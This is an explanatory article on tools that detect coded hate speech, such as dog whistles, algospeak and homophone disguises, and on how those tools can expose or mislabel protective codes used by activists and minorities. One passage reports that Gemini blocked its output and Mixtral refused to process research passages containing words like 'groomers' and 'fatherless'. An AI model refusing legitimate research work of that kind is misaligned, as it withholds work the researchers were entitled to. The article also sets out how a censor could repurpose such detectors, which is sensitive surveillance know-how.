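# How tools that detect coded hate speech can expose or penalise activists and marginalised groups

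## Coded speech, who uses it, and the two ways a detector can harm them

Coded language has an intended meaning that differs from its surface meaning and is clear mainly to people who know the code. Antisemites, racists and other hostile groups use it to attack people without alerting moderators or bystanders. Dissidents, protesters and minorities also use it to hide conversations from censors, police or hostile strangers. For about a decade, computer scientists have been building software that finds coded hate speech on social media. The same software can expose speech that attacks nobody, or wrongly flag it as hateful.

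The phrase "dual citizens" can be a hateful code for Jews. A user of Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, called for a petition to bar dual citizens from government positions. Most readers would miss the code and take this as a point about nationality law. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) explains that the phrase draws on a centuries-old suspicion about Jewish loyalty and on the more recent claim that all American Jews are also citizens of Israel.

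Chinese feminists adopted a protective code in 2018. The hashtag #MeTooInChina had drawn nearly 4.5 million clicks in two weeks on Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, when censors removed the posts and blocked the term, according to Euronews (2018). The activists switched to "rice bunny", which is pronounced *mi tu* in Chinese and sounds like "me too". Women used the new hashtag, with emojis of rice bowls and rabbit heads, to expose sexual harassment, according to *From #MeToo to #RiceBunny* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. Both codes work because insiders understand an accusation where outsiders see a reference to citizenship law or a rabbit.

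### Dog whistles, algospeak, reclaimed slurs and slang

A dog whistle is an expression with one meaning for the general public and a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. The standard example in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) is "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most people and "Jewish" to some antisemites. The literal meaning lets the speaker deny the coded one, since a politician who attacks the "cosmopolitan elite" has never mentioned Jews. The paper includes a glossary of 340 such expressions, mostly American, with more than 70 entries each for racist, antisemitic and transphobic usage. Some dog whistles are not hateful. For example, "wonder-working power" lets evangelical Christians recognise a fellow believer without other listeners noticing.

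Algospeak hides a post's meaning from automated moderation but leaves it plain to readers, whereas a dog whistle hides its meaning from outsiders. It uses altered spellings and substitute words. Examples in *Stronger Together* (2025) include "unalive" for killing or suicide and "seggs" for sex. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) defines algospeak as language that is high on two scales: how far the speaker has altered the wording, and how easily the addressee can still follow it. If the speaker alters the wording too little, the filter catches the post, and if they alter it too much, only initiates can read it.

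Real phrases can fall on both sides of that border. In January 2025 thousands of TikTok users began posting about "cute winter boots" that protect the wearer from "ice". They were discussing resistance to the Trump administration's immigration policy and to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). User Mag's *TikTok's 'cute winter boots' trend explained*, by the journalist Taylor Lorenz, classes the phrase as algospeak, but also notes that many of the videos made no sense to anyone who did not already know what they were about.

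A reclaimed slur is a term of abuse that members of the group it targets use among themselves with pride or affection. "Dyke" is an insult when a stranger shouts it at a lesbian, but usually not when she uses it for herself or a friend. Every listener knows the word and its history, so nobody is hiding anything. The meaning depends on who is speaking, and a program that processes only the text of a post doesn't have that information.

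In-group slang is the everyday vocabulary of a community. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist forums, defines in-group language as specialised language that shows closeness to the group and creates distance from outsiders, a definition that fits a white supremacist forum and a Black neighbourhood equally well. Outsiders can also adopt a group's slang. Racists now use "baby mama", which comes from African American English, as a jibe, and antisemites use "goy", the Yiddish word for a non-Jew, as a signal to one another. Both words are therefore in the glossary that Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled. A detector that takes its seed terms (the known coded words it uses to find others) from such a list may start with the vocabulary of the people it ought to protect.

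### Why people speak in code

Protective coded speech is coded language that people use to avoid surveillance, censorship or hostility, not to attack anyone. Mendelsohn and colleagues give two reasons for it, censorship and personal safety. They cite Fan Yang's research on the recoding of banned topics in China for the first, and Robin Queen's research on language and sexuality for the second.

Users who posted about boots suspected TikTok of suppressing left-wing politics. They also believed that its recommendation algorithm favours products, so a video ostensibly about footwear would reach more people than one about deportation. Some held up pages of handwriting while they talked about boots, because they thought AI systems read handwriting badly. A speaker can therefore want to hide their meaning from one audience while attracting the attention of another.

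Fear of identification gives critics of a government another reason to avoid plain words. *ACLU Sues Over Secretive Trump Administration Effort to 'Unmask' Online ICE Critics* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union sued the Trump administration in November 2026, alleging that it had used grand jury subpoenas to identify anonymous users who criticised ICE. A few days later, *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that two ICE units monitor public posts and that, according to an agency document, users can opt out by not posting. These cases involve general monitoring and legal compulsion, and neither report describes software for decoding language.

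*The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) offers a theoretical account of why coded speech persists. It models a population whose members differ in values and can signal them overtly or covertly. An overt signal tells everyone who receives it whether the sender is like them. A covert signal reaches fewer people, and only similar people notice it. When members can choose their partners, overt signals tend to do better because they sort people more efficiently. When they cannot, as when a teacher pairs two students for a project, a partner's dislike is harmful, and a covert signaller has given dissimilar people no cause for it. Covert signalling spreads if dislike does enough harm, if similar people are scarce enough, and if enough people stay neutral towards a stranger who has sent them no signal. These conditions roughly describe a small minority among neighbours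 and colleagues it did not choose. The model contains no detectors, but it suggests that a tool that lets outsiders decode the signal would expose the speaker to the harm the code was meant to avoid.

The experimental support is only suggestive. In *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (2022), van der Does, Galesic and colleagues found that participants chose a larger share of covert tweets when their audience included more political opponents. But the participants may have been responding to the payoffs on offer, without caring about their identity.

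Hostile groups use coded speech for many of the same reasons. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) analyses the comments under a single TikTok video with 70 million views. It describes users who relied on emojis, numbers and symbols to get past moderation and to mark who belonged, and who taught newcomers the correct usage. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts coded expressions by the operation that conceals the meaning. One of its examples is 161, which replaces each letter of AFA ("Anti-Fascist Action") with its position in the alphabet. Neo-Nazis encode the initials of "Heil Hitler" as 88 in the same way. Firoozfar and colleagues conclude that the mechanism shows how a speaker hides a meaning, but not why they hide it or whether it is harmful.

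### The warning in *Making FETCH! Happen*

EarShot, a system built by Sasse and colleagues, takes a list of known dog whistles and searches large collections of posts for new ones. They describe three risks in their ethics section. First, their work is based on American usage, so the system may flag expressions that are not dog whistles elsewhere. Second, a tool for finding hidden language could have "the unintended consequence of exposing language" that protects activism or marginalised groups. Third, the system may disproportionately label the speech of minority communities as dog whistles; ordinary hate-speech detectors have shown a similar bias.

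As a remedy, they recommend that people review what the system returns. Given the importance of addressing hate speech, they judge that the benefits of a carefully managed system outweigh the potential harms "when implemented responsibly".

They assert this balance without testing it. Their reported scores measure how many known dog whistles each method recovers from Reddit, Gab and Twitter. None measures how often the system surfaces a protective code, or what then happens to the people who used it. The condition about responsible implementation also makes the judgement hard to refute, because any harm could be counted as evidence that the deployment was irresponsible. Oversight also reduces some of the three risks more than others. A reviewer can remove a phrase that the system has misread, but by the time they review a correctly decoded protest slogan, they have already learned what it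 means.

There is still a serious case for building such tools, because coded hate that goes undetected also harms minorities. Mendelsohn and colleagues filled 237 hateful sentence templates with slurs, ordinary group names or dog whistles and ran the results through Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google. It rated the dog-whistle versions as less toxic, although the surrounding sentences were equally hateful. The researchers did not model dog-whistle use themselves. They called this a natural next step and urged anyone who attempted it to reduce the danger to people who speak in code under authoritarian governments or for their own safety. Sasse and colleagues modelled dog-whistle use two years later, with the 2023 glossary providing the reference answers for two of their three tests.

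### Exposure and misclassification

Exposure is the harm done when a detector correctly reveals protective coded speech or the people who use it. Misclassification is the harm done when a detector wrongly labels harmless speech as hateful. If a Weibo censor used a program to learn what "rice bunny" stands for, the women who used the hashtag would lose the protection it gave them. If a program marked a Black man's post about his "baby mama" as racist, he might lose the post or the account. A more accurate detector would help him but put the women at greater risk.

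The same post can lead to both harms if a filter mistakes it for a threat and the reviewer who opens it works out the code. The boots posts show how hard it can be to tell coded speech from a threat. User Mag reported that some of them appeared to refer to firearms. The Virginia Fusion Center, a state office that shares intelligence with police, explained the phrase to law enforcement in a bulletin. The center found no concrete evidence from official sources of widespread violent intent but still advised that such language "requires sophisticated monitoring tools". People exposed the phrase in this case, as the bulletin does not credit software with finding it and conservative video makers were also explaining it to their followers.

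Researchers often discuss exposure as "dual use", a term with competing definitions. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines it for language technology as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. This excludes unintended side effects such as bias, and therefore misclassification. The paper contrasts this with an older definition by Hovy and Spruit, "unintended consequences of research", which leaves out malicious reuse. Exposure falls partly under each definition. A hostile government that turns a dog-whistle detector on dissidents is reusing it maliciously, whereas a moderator who comes across a protest code while looking for antisemitism exposes it unintentionally. *Thorny Roses* also limits "harm" to violence as opposed to sanction, meaning violence that those in power regard as justified. Read literally, that would leave out a state that lawfully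 punishes people for a hashtag, which is one of the most important cases here.

### What the usual scores count

Evaluations of detectors mostly report precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall, the share of all correct items that the detector finds. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Suppose a detector reads 1,000 posts and flags 100 of them, as in this invented example:

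| Kind of post | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful code | 50 | 40 |
| Protective code | 50 | 30 |
| No code, harmless | 900 | 30 |

If the task is to find hateful code, 40 of the 100 flags are correct, so precision is 40%. Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The detector wrongly flags 60 of the 950 harmless posts, a false positive rate of about 6%, but for the protective posts alone the rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

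If the task is instead to find coded language of any kind, as it is for Firoozfar and colleagues, the detector flags the same posts, but the 30 protective ones now count as correct detections. Precision rises to 70% and the false positive rate falls to about 3%, but the protesters are just as exposed.

The balance between recall and precision also matters. When Firoozfar and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.4 their list of concealment methods, its recall for individual coded expressions rose from 48% to 62%, but its precision fell from 79% to 71%. They warn against treating such output as an automatic moderation rule. Sasse and colleagues use a combined score that favours precision, to spare human reviewers, but they report no false positive rate. Their scoring accepts only terms on the list of known dog whistles, so a protest code found by EarShot would count as an error, the same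 as an unrelated noun.

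## How software finds coded words

The simplest way to find coded hate speech is to search for words from a list. This method cannot distinguish coded uses from literal ones, and it misses altered spellings and terms the list's compilers didn't know. Researchers have built methods to address each of these problems, but most still need a list of known coded words, either to run the system or to score it, so gaps and mistakes in the list affect the results or the scores.

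### Word lists

Mendelsohn and colleagues gathered the root terms in their glossary from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and community wikis, including RationalWiki's "Alt-right glossary". The roots have more than 1,000 surface forms, which are grammatical variants and closely related terms. Each entry gives the covert meaning, the kind of speaker it signals, an explanation with its source, and a real example.

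A program that uses the list searches a text for every surface form and returns the matches. Mendelsohn and colleagues did this with a century of speeches from the US Congress and counted every match, whatever the speaker meant. Racial dog whistles became more frequent after the Supreme Court ordered the integration of public schools in 1954, as historians had already described. Crude matching can show a trend like this because the literal uses are spread over a hundred years of speeches. It is much less useful for judging a single post. "Bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" are on the list as antisemitic codes, but most people who write them use them literally.

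Lists of coded words also go out of date. Willie Horton was a Black man convicted of rape and murder whose face appeared in a television advertisement for George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign. That year, the members of Congress who mentioned him were extremely conservative on average. Critics then called the advertisement racist, and the speakers who used his name were soon more liberal on average. A program that still searches for "Willie Horton" will therefore probably flag people criticising the advertisement.

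Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, tried to build a list that records how meanings have changed. They pooled nine existing lexicons of abusive language, which gave them 21,263 raw entries, and looked for words with both a harmless sense and a derogatory one, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet", which became insults but kept their old meanings. After several rounds of filtering, 19 words remained, with 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory or hateful ones between them. The filters were strict, so this count is a poor guide to how many such words exist. For example, a word had to appear at least four times in American newspapers printed between 1770 and 1964, which excludes words coined online. Most of the older lexicons list a word without its separate senses, so a program that relies on them can't distinguish "snowflake" in a weather report from the insult.

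### Telling a coded use from a literal one

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, used language models to separate coded uses from literal ones. They searched Reddit comments from 45 controversial forums and the congressional record for the glossary's terms, and found about 7.1 million passages. They then gave GPT-4 one term, its coded meaning and ten passages containing the term, and asked which passages used it as a dog whistle. Because the model's answers varied from run to run, they asked three times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. From 100,000 randomly chosen passages, they obtained 16,550 coded examples covering 298 terms.

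The method's precision was about 96% in a small preliminary test, but 85.3% when the researchers checked 400 of the finished examples by hand. In some of the mistakes, the word was a dog whistle, but its target was different from the one in the glossary. For instance, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but some Reddit users apply it to liberals. Counting these cases as correct raises the precision to 89.4%.

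Most of the remaining errors involved people discussing the coded language. In 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney told Congress that Muslims abroad feared the United States would turn its campaign against terrorism into a war on Islam. She was objecting to the association between Muslims and terrorism, but the method grouped her speech with those that exploit it. Such errors affect the people most likely to discuss a dog whistle in public, including its targets.

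The agreement rule, which requires consistent answers, raises precision but lowers recall, and Kruk and colleagues do not estimate how many coded uses it missed among the 100,000 passages. Google's Gemini also blocked its own output on passages with words such as "groomers", and Mixtral, an open model, refused to process "fatherless".

The method works only for terms whose coded meaning somebody has already written down. Kruk and colleagues also tested models without that help, on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. GPT-4 was right 85% of the time about whether a sentence contained one, 60% when it had to identify the expression and 55% when it had to define it. Paid crowd workers did worse on all three tasks, at 67%, 49% and 47%. The best model, Gemini with a few examples in its prompt, reached 87%, 76% and 74%. A model could thus classify a post correctly for the wrong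 reason, often because it had reacted to some other provocative phrase, and a moderator who saw only the classification could not tell.

### The FETCH! task

A researcher could ask a language model for terms that are on no list. Mendelsohn and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, which produced 153 of their 340 terms. It produced 69% of the formal ones, such as "family values", but only 13% of those that began on the internet and one of the symbols and emojis. The researchers suspect that the model learned many of its answers from articles exposing the terms as dog whistles. If so, it would be least useful for new codes that nobody has written about.

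The alternative is to search the places where people use the codes. Sasse and colleagues presented a test of this approach, called FETCH!, at a computational linguistics conference in Vienna in July 2025. A system receives a large collection of posts and some dog whistles that occur in it, called seed terms, and must find other dog whistles in the same posts.

The three collections differ in how thickly the dog whistles are spread:

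- The Reddit collection has about 16,000 posts from the dataset that Kruk and colleagues built. GPT-4 had already picked out a dog whistle in every one of them, so Sasse and colleagues call this the synthetic case.
- The Gab collection has about 300,000 posts, which a program downloaded in sequence over a short period. Dog whistles are more common there than on most platforms.
- The Twitter collection has 7 million English-language posts from 2017 to 2022. Six million contain no known dog whistle, and one million contain at least one match for a listed term. Sasse and colleagues call this the realistic case.

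The Twitter collection is less realistic than its name suggests. One post in seven contains a listed term because the researchers deliberately added such posts. They found these posts by matching text against a list that includes "Google", "Skype", "welfare" and "public school". Many of the million posts must therefore use these words in their ordinary sense, to discuss search engines or schools.

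For each collection, the researchers randomly split the listed terms that occur in it into two groups with the same mix of short and long phrases. The system gets 20% of the terms as seeds and has to find the other 80%, which are hidden. Finding any variant of a root term counts as finding that term. Recall is the share of hidden terms the system finds.

The score that ranks the systems is F0.5, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

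F0.5 = (1.25 × P × R) / (0.25 × P + R)

The more familiar F1 score weights precision and recall equally, whereas F0.5 gives more weight to precision. With a precision of 20.31% and a recall of 56.30%, F0.5 is 23.29%, close to the precision, while F1 would be 29.85%.

### How EarShot searches for new terms

Older discovery methods work mostly on individual words. Word2Vec, the best known, uses the whole collection of texts to give each word a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers took the ten nearest words to each seed, then the ten nearest to each of those, and so on for up to ten rounds. The results were usually best after one or two rounds. A second type of method blanks out a seed term in up to 2,000 sentences and uses a language model such as BERT to fill the gap. The simpler version can produce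 only single items from the model's fixed vocabulary, so it cannot produce "dual citizens".

EarShot compares whole posts:

1. A small language model turns every post in the collection into a vector, and a database stores the vectors. Posts with similar meanings end up close together.
2. The system looks up the posts that contain a seed term and retrieves the nearest other post to each one.
3. It extracts candidate terms from the retrieved posts by one of two routes, DIRECT or PREDICT.

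Suppose "cosmopolitan elite" is a seed and one post complains that the cosmopolitan elite runs the banks. The post's nearest neighbour might make the same complaint about "globalists". The two posts share hardly any words, but their vectors are close, so "globalists" becomes a candidate. The retrieval step doesn't check whether either post is hateful, so seeds from a protest movement would bring back other posts from that movement.

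In DIRECT, a language model reads each retrieved post and lists any dog whistles in it. The prompt defines a dog whistle as coded political language used "to garner support from a particular group without provoking opposition". This definition does not mention hatred, so a model that followed it literally could correctly list a dissident's code word as a dog whistle.

PREDICT takes less computation and has two stages. First, a filter discards posts that look harmless. The filter is either an ordinary hate-speech or toxicity classifier, with whatever biases it has, or a language model that answers yes or no when asked whether a post contains a dog whistle. Then a keyword extractor, a program that picks out the most important words in a text, selects its top candidates from the remaining posts.

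People use dog whistles partly to get past classifiers, and in the classifier version, a post the classifier misses never reaches the keyword extractor. The extractor can also miss the coded word, which may not be the most important word in the post.

### How well discovery works

The table gives the best result for Word2Vec and for each version of EarShot, in per cent. Sasse and colleagues chose the best settings using the same F0.5 scores they report, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

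| Collection | Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Word2Vec | 5.50 | 8.40 | 5.91 |
| Reddit | DIRECT | 20.31 | 56.30 | 23.29 |
| Reddit | PREDICT | 14.86 | 13.45 | 14.55 |
| Gab | Word2Vec | 1.64 | 4.12 | 1.86 |
| Gab | DIRECT | 2.97 | 13.58 | 3.52 |
| Gab | PREDICT | 14.81 | 1.65 | 5.70 |
| Twitter | Word2Vec | 2.97 | 1.47 | 2.47 |
| Twitter | DIRECT | 0.94 | 60.29 | 1.17 |
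| Twitter | PREDICT | 10.00 | 1.47 | 4.63 |

The methods that fill in blanks did worse than Word2Vec everywhere, with a best score of 2.03 on Reddit. According to the paper's summary, all the older methods scored below 5%, but Word2Vec scored 5.91 on Reddit.

The percentages are easier to judge as counts. On Reddit there were 238 hidden terms, so DIRECT found 134 of them, and its precision implies that it returned about 660 candidates in all. A person could read through that in an afternoon. On Twitter it found more than 80 of roughly 140 hidden terms, but the same arithmetic gives something like 9,000 candidates, far too many for a reviewer to check carefully. PREDICT found two hidden terms on Twitter, among about twenty candidates. (The Gab figures do not convert reliably. The paper gives 77 as the number of listed terms on Gab, but its appendix names well over a hundred.)

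Neither version of EarShot is therefore usable on an ordinary platform, because DIRECT returns too many false positives and PREDICT finds very few coded words. PREDICT scores highest on Twitter only because F0.5 favours precision, and its recall is no better than Word2Vec's. Sasse and colleagues attribute DIRECT's low precision to language models identifying dog whistles too readily. The seed words probably contribute too, because EarShot retrieves a neighbour for every post that contains one, including posts that use the word literally. Such posts must be numerous on Twitter.

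Some of the apparent errors could be real dog whistles missing from the reference list, which the system is meant to find. Sasse and colleagues checked the output of their best systems for these. On Reddit they found "zogbots", a term for people who supposedly obey a Jewish-controlled government. On Gab they found "Wakanda", the fictional African country in the film *Black Panther*, which some users write in place of a racial slur. On Twitter the best system found nothing new. They also counted "oligarchy" and "brainwashing" as new dog whistles, but these are much weaker cases. The post they quote for "oligarchy" does mention the "deep state", a phrase that often alludes to a Jewish conspiracy, but "oligarchy" is common in political arguments of all kinds. A platform that added it to its list would flag many people who are criticising the rich.

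No model found the emojis, such as the milk emoji or the "OK" sign. The models also missed ambiguous phrases like "Federal Reserve" and several recent coinages, including "jogger", which racists adopted in 2020 after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running. On Gab, EarShot's best version returned mainly open slurs, while Word2Vec found subtler terms. On Reddit, EarShot found political phrases that Word2Vec missed, such as "entitlement program", and a few newer terms. Overall, EarShot mostly found old or overt language, although it was intended to find terms that were new and covert.

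These results also depend on a reference list that the language models may have seen during training, as Sasse and colleagues acknowledge. Such exposure would inflate the scores. This would matter most for the newest terms, because the results don't show whether a model discovered a term or remembered it.

### Results with stronger models

EarShot used small open language models released in 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Sasse and colleagues chose them because other researchers could run them easily. Much stronger models now exist, but the later studies test a different task, so their results cannot show how EarShot would perform with one.

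Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether three models from 2026 could tell which of 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts contained coded language. With the researchers' list of concealment methods in the prompt, GPT-5.4 classified about 84% of the posts correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 about 83%. A Word2Vec method, which compares words with known seed words, classified 52% correctly. Because 55% of the posts contained no coded language, answering "no" for every post would have been more accurate than the Word2Vec method.

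The prompt made a large difference for some kinds of code. When people encrypted a word by a fixed rule, such as replacing letters with numbers, GPT-5.4 caught 59% of the posts without the list and 95% with it. Someone who knows how codes work can therefore improve a detector without knowing the particular code.

Performance was less even in Chinese. On 800 Google Maps reviews, GPT-5.4 was right 58% of the time without the list and 70% with it, while Sonnet 4.6 reached 81%. Another test on Chinese reviews, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), takes its title from a customer's code for bad food. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of precision and recall among the models compared. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, and a small Qwen model had the highest precision. Neither set of reviews has much to do with hate speech, but the results show that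 current models can find harmless codes, sometimes well.

These accuracy figures would not carry over to a live platform. About half the posts and reviews that Firoozfar and colleagues used were coded, but the share in an ordinary feed is much smaller. Suppose a detector catches 80% of coded posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If half of all posts are coded, 89% of its flags are correct. If one in a hundred is coded, only about 7% are. A better model would raise both percentages, but coded posts would still be rare, and that rarity ruined DIRECT's precision on Twitter.

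Software can also find coded words using clues other than meaning. *IYKYK* describes an earlier method by the researcher de Kock that builds lists of extremist in-group words from social and temporal patterns in online conversations. Such a method may find terms whose wording doesn't hint at a coded meaning. It would draw attention to the people who use a word as well as to the word itself.

### Undoing disguised spelling

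The methods above rely on the coded word appearing in its usual form. Chinese internet users often replace it with characters that sound similar. The word for "rubbish", *lā jī*, is a common insult, and many people write it with the characters for "spicy chicken", *là jī*. A filter that looks for the original characters misses the insult.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, built a system called C2TU that replaces the disguised words in a sentence with the originals. It needs a lexicon of toxic words in their plain form, with 387 entries for one of the two test collections and 115 for the other. It also needs a homophone graph, a network that links every pair of characters with the same or a similar pronunciation. The graph ignores tone and allows for common regional confusions, such as *n* with *l* and *sh* with *s*.

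C2TU first compares every stretch of the sentence with every toxic word of the same length. If each character is linked to its counterpart in the graph, the pair becomes a candidate. This catches almost every disguised form of a listed word, but also many innocent words. For example, *gān jìng* ("clean") matches *gàng jīng*, an insult for someone who argues for the sake of it.

A language model then filters the candidates by estimating which version of the sentence is more likely. Call the sentence as written X, and the sentence with the toxic word put in X′. The system computes:

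log P(X) − log P(X′)

A negative result means that the toxic version is the more natural sentence. Comparing whole sentences shows which word fits its surroundings better. The probability of a word given its surroundings equals the probability of the whole sentence divided by the probability of the surroundings, which are the same in both versions and so cancel out. C2TU makes the replacement with the most negative result, recalculates the rest, and stops when no replacement would make the sentence more likely.

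Most of the method's precision comes from the filter. On the harder of the two collections, matching alone correctly restored only 9.74% of the characters it changed. Adding the filter raised precision to 90.41% but lowered recall from 77.83% to 64.13%. Three human judges reviewed 200 of the restored sentences and found no disguise left in 89% of them.

C2TU restores only words that are in its lexicon, so it cannot discover new slang, and it does not handle emojis or characters split into parts. For the second collection's lexicon, Ma and colleagues used the keywords with which other researchers had gathered posts about race, gender and region. These appear to include neutral words, because in one published error the system replaced a disguised word for "girls" with the ordinary word for "women", and it can insert only words from its lexicon. The method identifies toxic words only by that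 list, so it would work just as well with a list of banned political terms.

The high scores are also partly due to the test. Software had created the disguised words by swapping in characters with similar sounds, and C2TU reverses much the same operation. Guo, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Pronunciation* that real users are more inventive. They collected 500 disguised comments from RedNote, a Chinese social network, half of them offensive and half harmless wordplay or typing errors. One comment reads "This building is sheltered from the wind" but in Chinese sounds roughly like "This idiot has gone crazy", and GPT-4o took it for a remark about a building.

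OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model that Guo and colleagues tested, found 54% of the offensive comments, with a precision of 88%. The other models missed more when told to reason step by step, because they reasoned about the literal meaning. Adding the pronunciation in Latin letters raised GPT-4o's recall from 44% to 50%, with almost no loss of precision. These classification scores are not directly comparable with C2TU's, but they suggest that C2TU would score lower on disguises that people made up themselves.

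Newer models still have trouble with Chinese characters whose appearance has been altered. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They split characters into their parts or swapped in similar shapes from other scripts. For example, the character for "add" became the characters for "strength" and "mouth" side by side. Human readers identified 99% of the altered characters without context. The alterations increased the share of harmful posts the models missed by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of posts not calling for action that they wrongly flagged by 4.7 points. The models made errors at every stage, from reading the characters to working out the message and judging it. Disguising a harmless post can therefore make it more likely to be flagged, even though people often disguise posts to avoid being flagged.

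## How the same methods can expose protest and minority speech

Very little in a system such as EarShot is specific to hate speech. Its operator decides what it looks for by choosing the seed terms and writing the instructions for the language model that reads the retrieved posts. The system retrieves those posts by searching for ones similar in meaning to posts that contain a seed term, and this search does not measure malice.

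Suppose a censor gave the system an archive of Weibo posts and the seed "rice bunny". The posts containing the phrase would mostly be about sexual harassment, so their nearest neighbours would probably be other women's accounts of it. If some of those women had switched to a newer code, the language model might pick out the new wording, as it did with "zogbots" in antisemitic posts on Reddit. The censor would have to change the seeds but could leave the prompt almost unchanged, because the prompt's definition of a dog whistle does not mention hatred.

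A censor using EarShot would have to choose its language-model filter, because the ordinary hate-speech classifier that one version can use as a filter would discard most of the women's posts. C2TU would need only a different word list, but a classifier trained on thousands of labelled hateful posts would need thousands of new examples. The argument that detection methods can serve any purpose therefore applies best to discovery systems and to general language models, whose task is set by a prompt.

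A censor who redirected such a system could expect the same large number of errors that EarShot produced on Twitter. The censor would also need at least one code word to start from, so this method would be of little use against a group whose code no outsider has noticed.

### How accuracy affects each harm

A more accurate detector of coded language can wrongly flag fewer ordinary posts and still expose more people who use code to protect themselves. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented posts, the detector flagged 30 of the 50 protective posts and 30 of the 900 that contained no code. Suppose an improved detector flags 48 of the protective posts and 5 of those without code. It would wrongly flag 25 fewer ordinary posts but expose 18 more protective ones.

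A detector meant to flag only coded hate speech exposes protest speech less directly. As it improves, it shows moderators fewer posts that use code for protection, and a perfect one would show them none in normal use. But to recognise that a protest slogan isn't hateful, the system has to work out roughly what the slogan means. If it is a general language model, its operator can ask for that interpretation by rewriting the prompt. A better detector would therefore be more dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted to find protest codes. Accuracy scores do not measure who controls the prompt or who can read the discarded posts.

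### Harmless codes in restaurant reviews

The most direct evidence that general language models can detect coded language that attacks nobody comes from restaurant reviews. A plain complaint on Google Maps can bring social pressure or retaliation, so some Chinese-speaking customers disguise theirs. *Bù hǎo chī* ("not tasty"), said quickly, sounds like *bào chī* ("newspaper eat"), so one customer wrote "newspaper eat" in English. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* presents CodedLang, a benchmark of such reviews.

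The researchers started with 23 coded reviews from social media posts and news reports. They also read all 5,391 Chinese-language reviews in a collection about American restaurants and found coded language in only 19, or 0.35%. They used these examples to build a dictionary of 100 coded words and phrases, then searched for these terms in a much larger collection of reviews of American businesses. They checked the matches by hand, added any new codes to the dictionary and searched again until they found no new ones. They also used a dictionary of homophones from Chinese social networks. The finished benchmark has 7,744 hand-labelled reviews, of which 900 are coded.

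This procedure uses seed terms to find candidates, which people then check, and it worked on codes that have nothing to do with hatred. The researchers sorted what they found into seven categories, and a review can belong to more than one.

| Category | How the writer hides the meaning | Example | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous homophone | A real word that sounds like the intended one | "fried chicken" for "super" | 333 |
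| Non-lexical homophone | Characters with the right sound that form no real word | "grey often" for "very" | 292 |
| Phonetic substitution | Letters or phonetic symbols | "nb" for a vulgar word of praise | 200 |
| Emoji substitution | An emoji with a meaning other than its usual one | a hamburger in a word for "silly" | 48 |
| Cipher | A whole sentence with no clear literal meaning | a string of letters and stray characters | 47 |
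| Orthographic substitution | Characters that look like the intended one | "mouth" and "beg" for "eat" | 34 |
| Cross-lingual encoding | Sounds carried over into another language | "newspaper eat" for "not tasty" | 7 |

Some of these customers call bad food "spicy chicken", a substitute for "rubbish" that people also use as an insult. Software that decodes the phrase for a moderator also decodes it for a restaurant owner who wants to know which customers were complaining.

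The researchers asked five language models whether each review contained coded language. The prompt, which did not mention hate, defined coded language as intentional concealment of meaning, gave examples of each category and excluded dialect and jargon.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
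| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The researchers conclude that even strong models can fail to identify coded language, which is a fair reading for anyone who wants reliable translation. But the five models detected 79% to 92% of it, which is a problem for a customer who hoped to go unnoticed. None of the five is among the most capable models available in late 2026, so newer models may detect more.

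Coded reviews make up 12% of the benchmark, far more than in ordinary use. DeepSeek's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews. If 0.35% of reviews were coded, as in the restaurant collection, only about one flag in twelve would be correct. The true share might be higher, since roughly 1,500 of the benchmark's uncoded reviews came from the search for coded ones and are probably harder to classify than average. These false alarms protect people who write in code only if they deter whoever uses the tool. A platform that deleted every flagged review would anger many innocent customers. An investigator might accept the errors, however, because the tool would narrow 100,000 reviews to about 3,400, including some 280 of the 350 coded ones.

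A second experiment tested whether the code hid the customer's opinion. The models guessed each review's star rating from its text, and the researchers measured the average squared error, where lower is better. GPT-5 mini's error was 0.68 on coded reviews, 0.55 when the researchers replaced the codes with their plain meanings, and 0.65 when they replaced each coded phrase with a blank marker. The model therefore guessed about as well without seeing the coded phrases, presumably because the rest of the review revealed the opinion.

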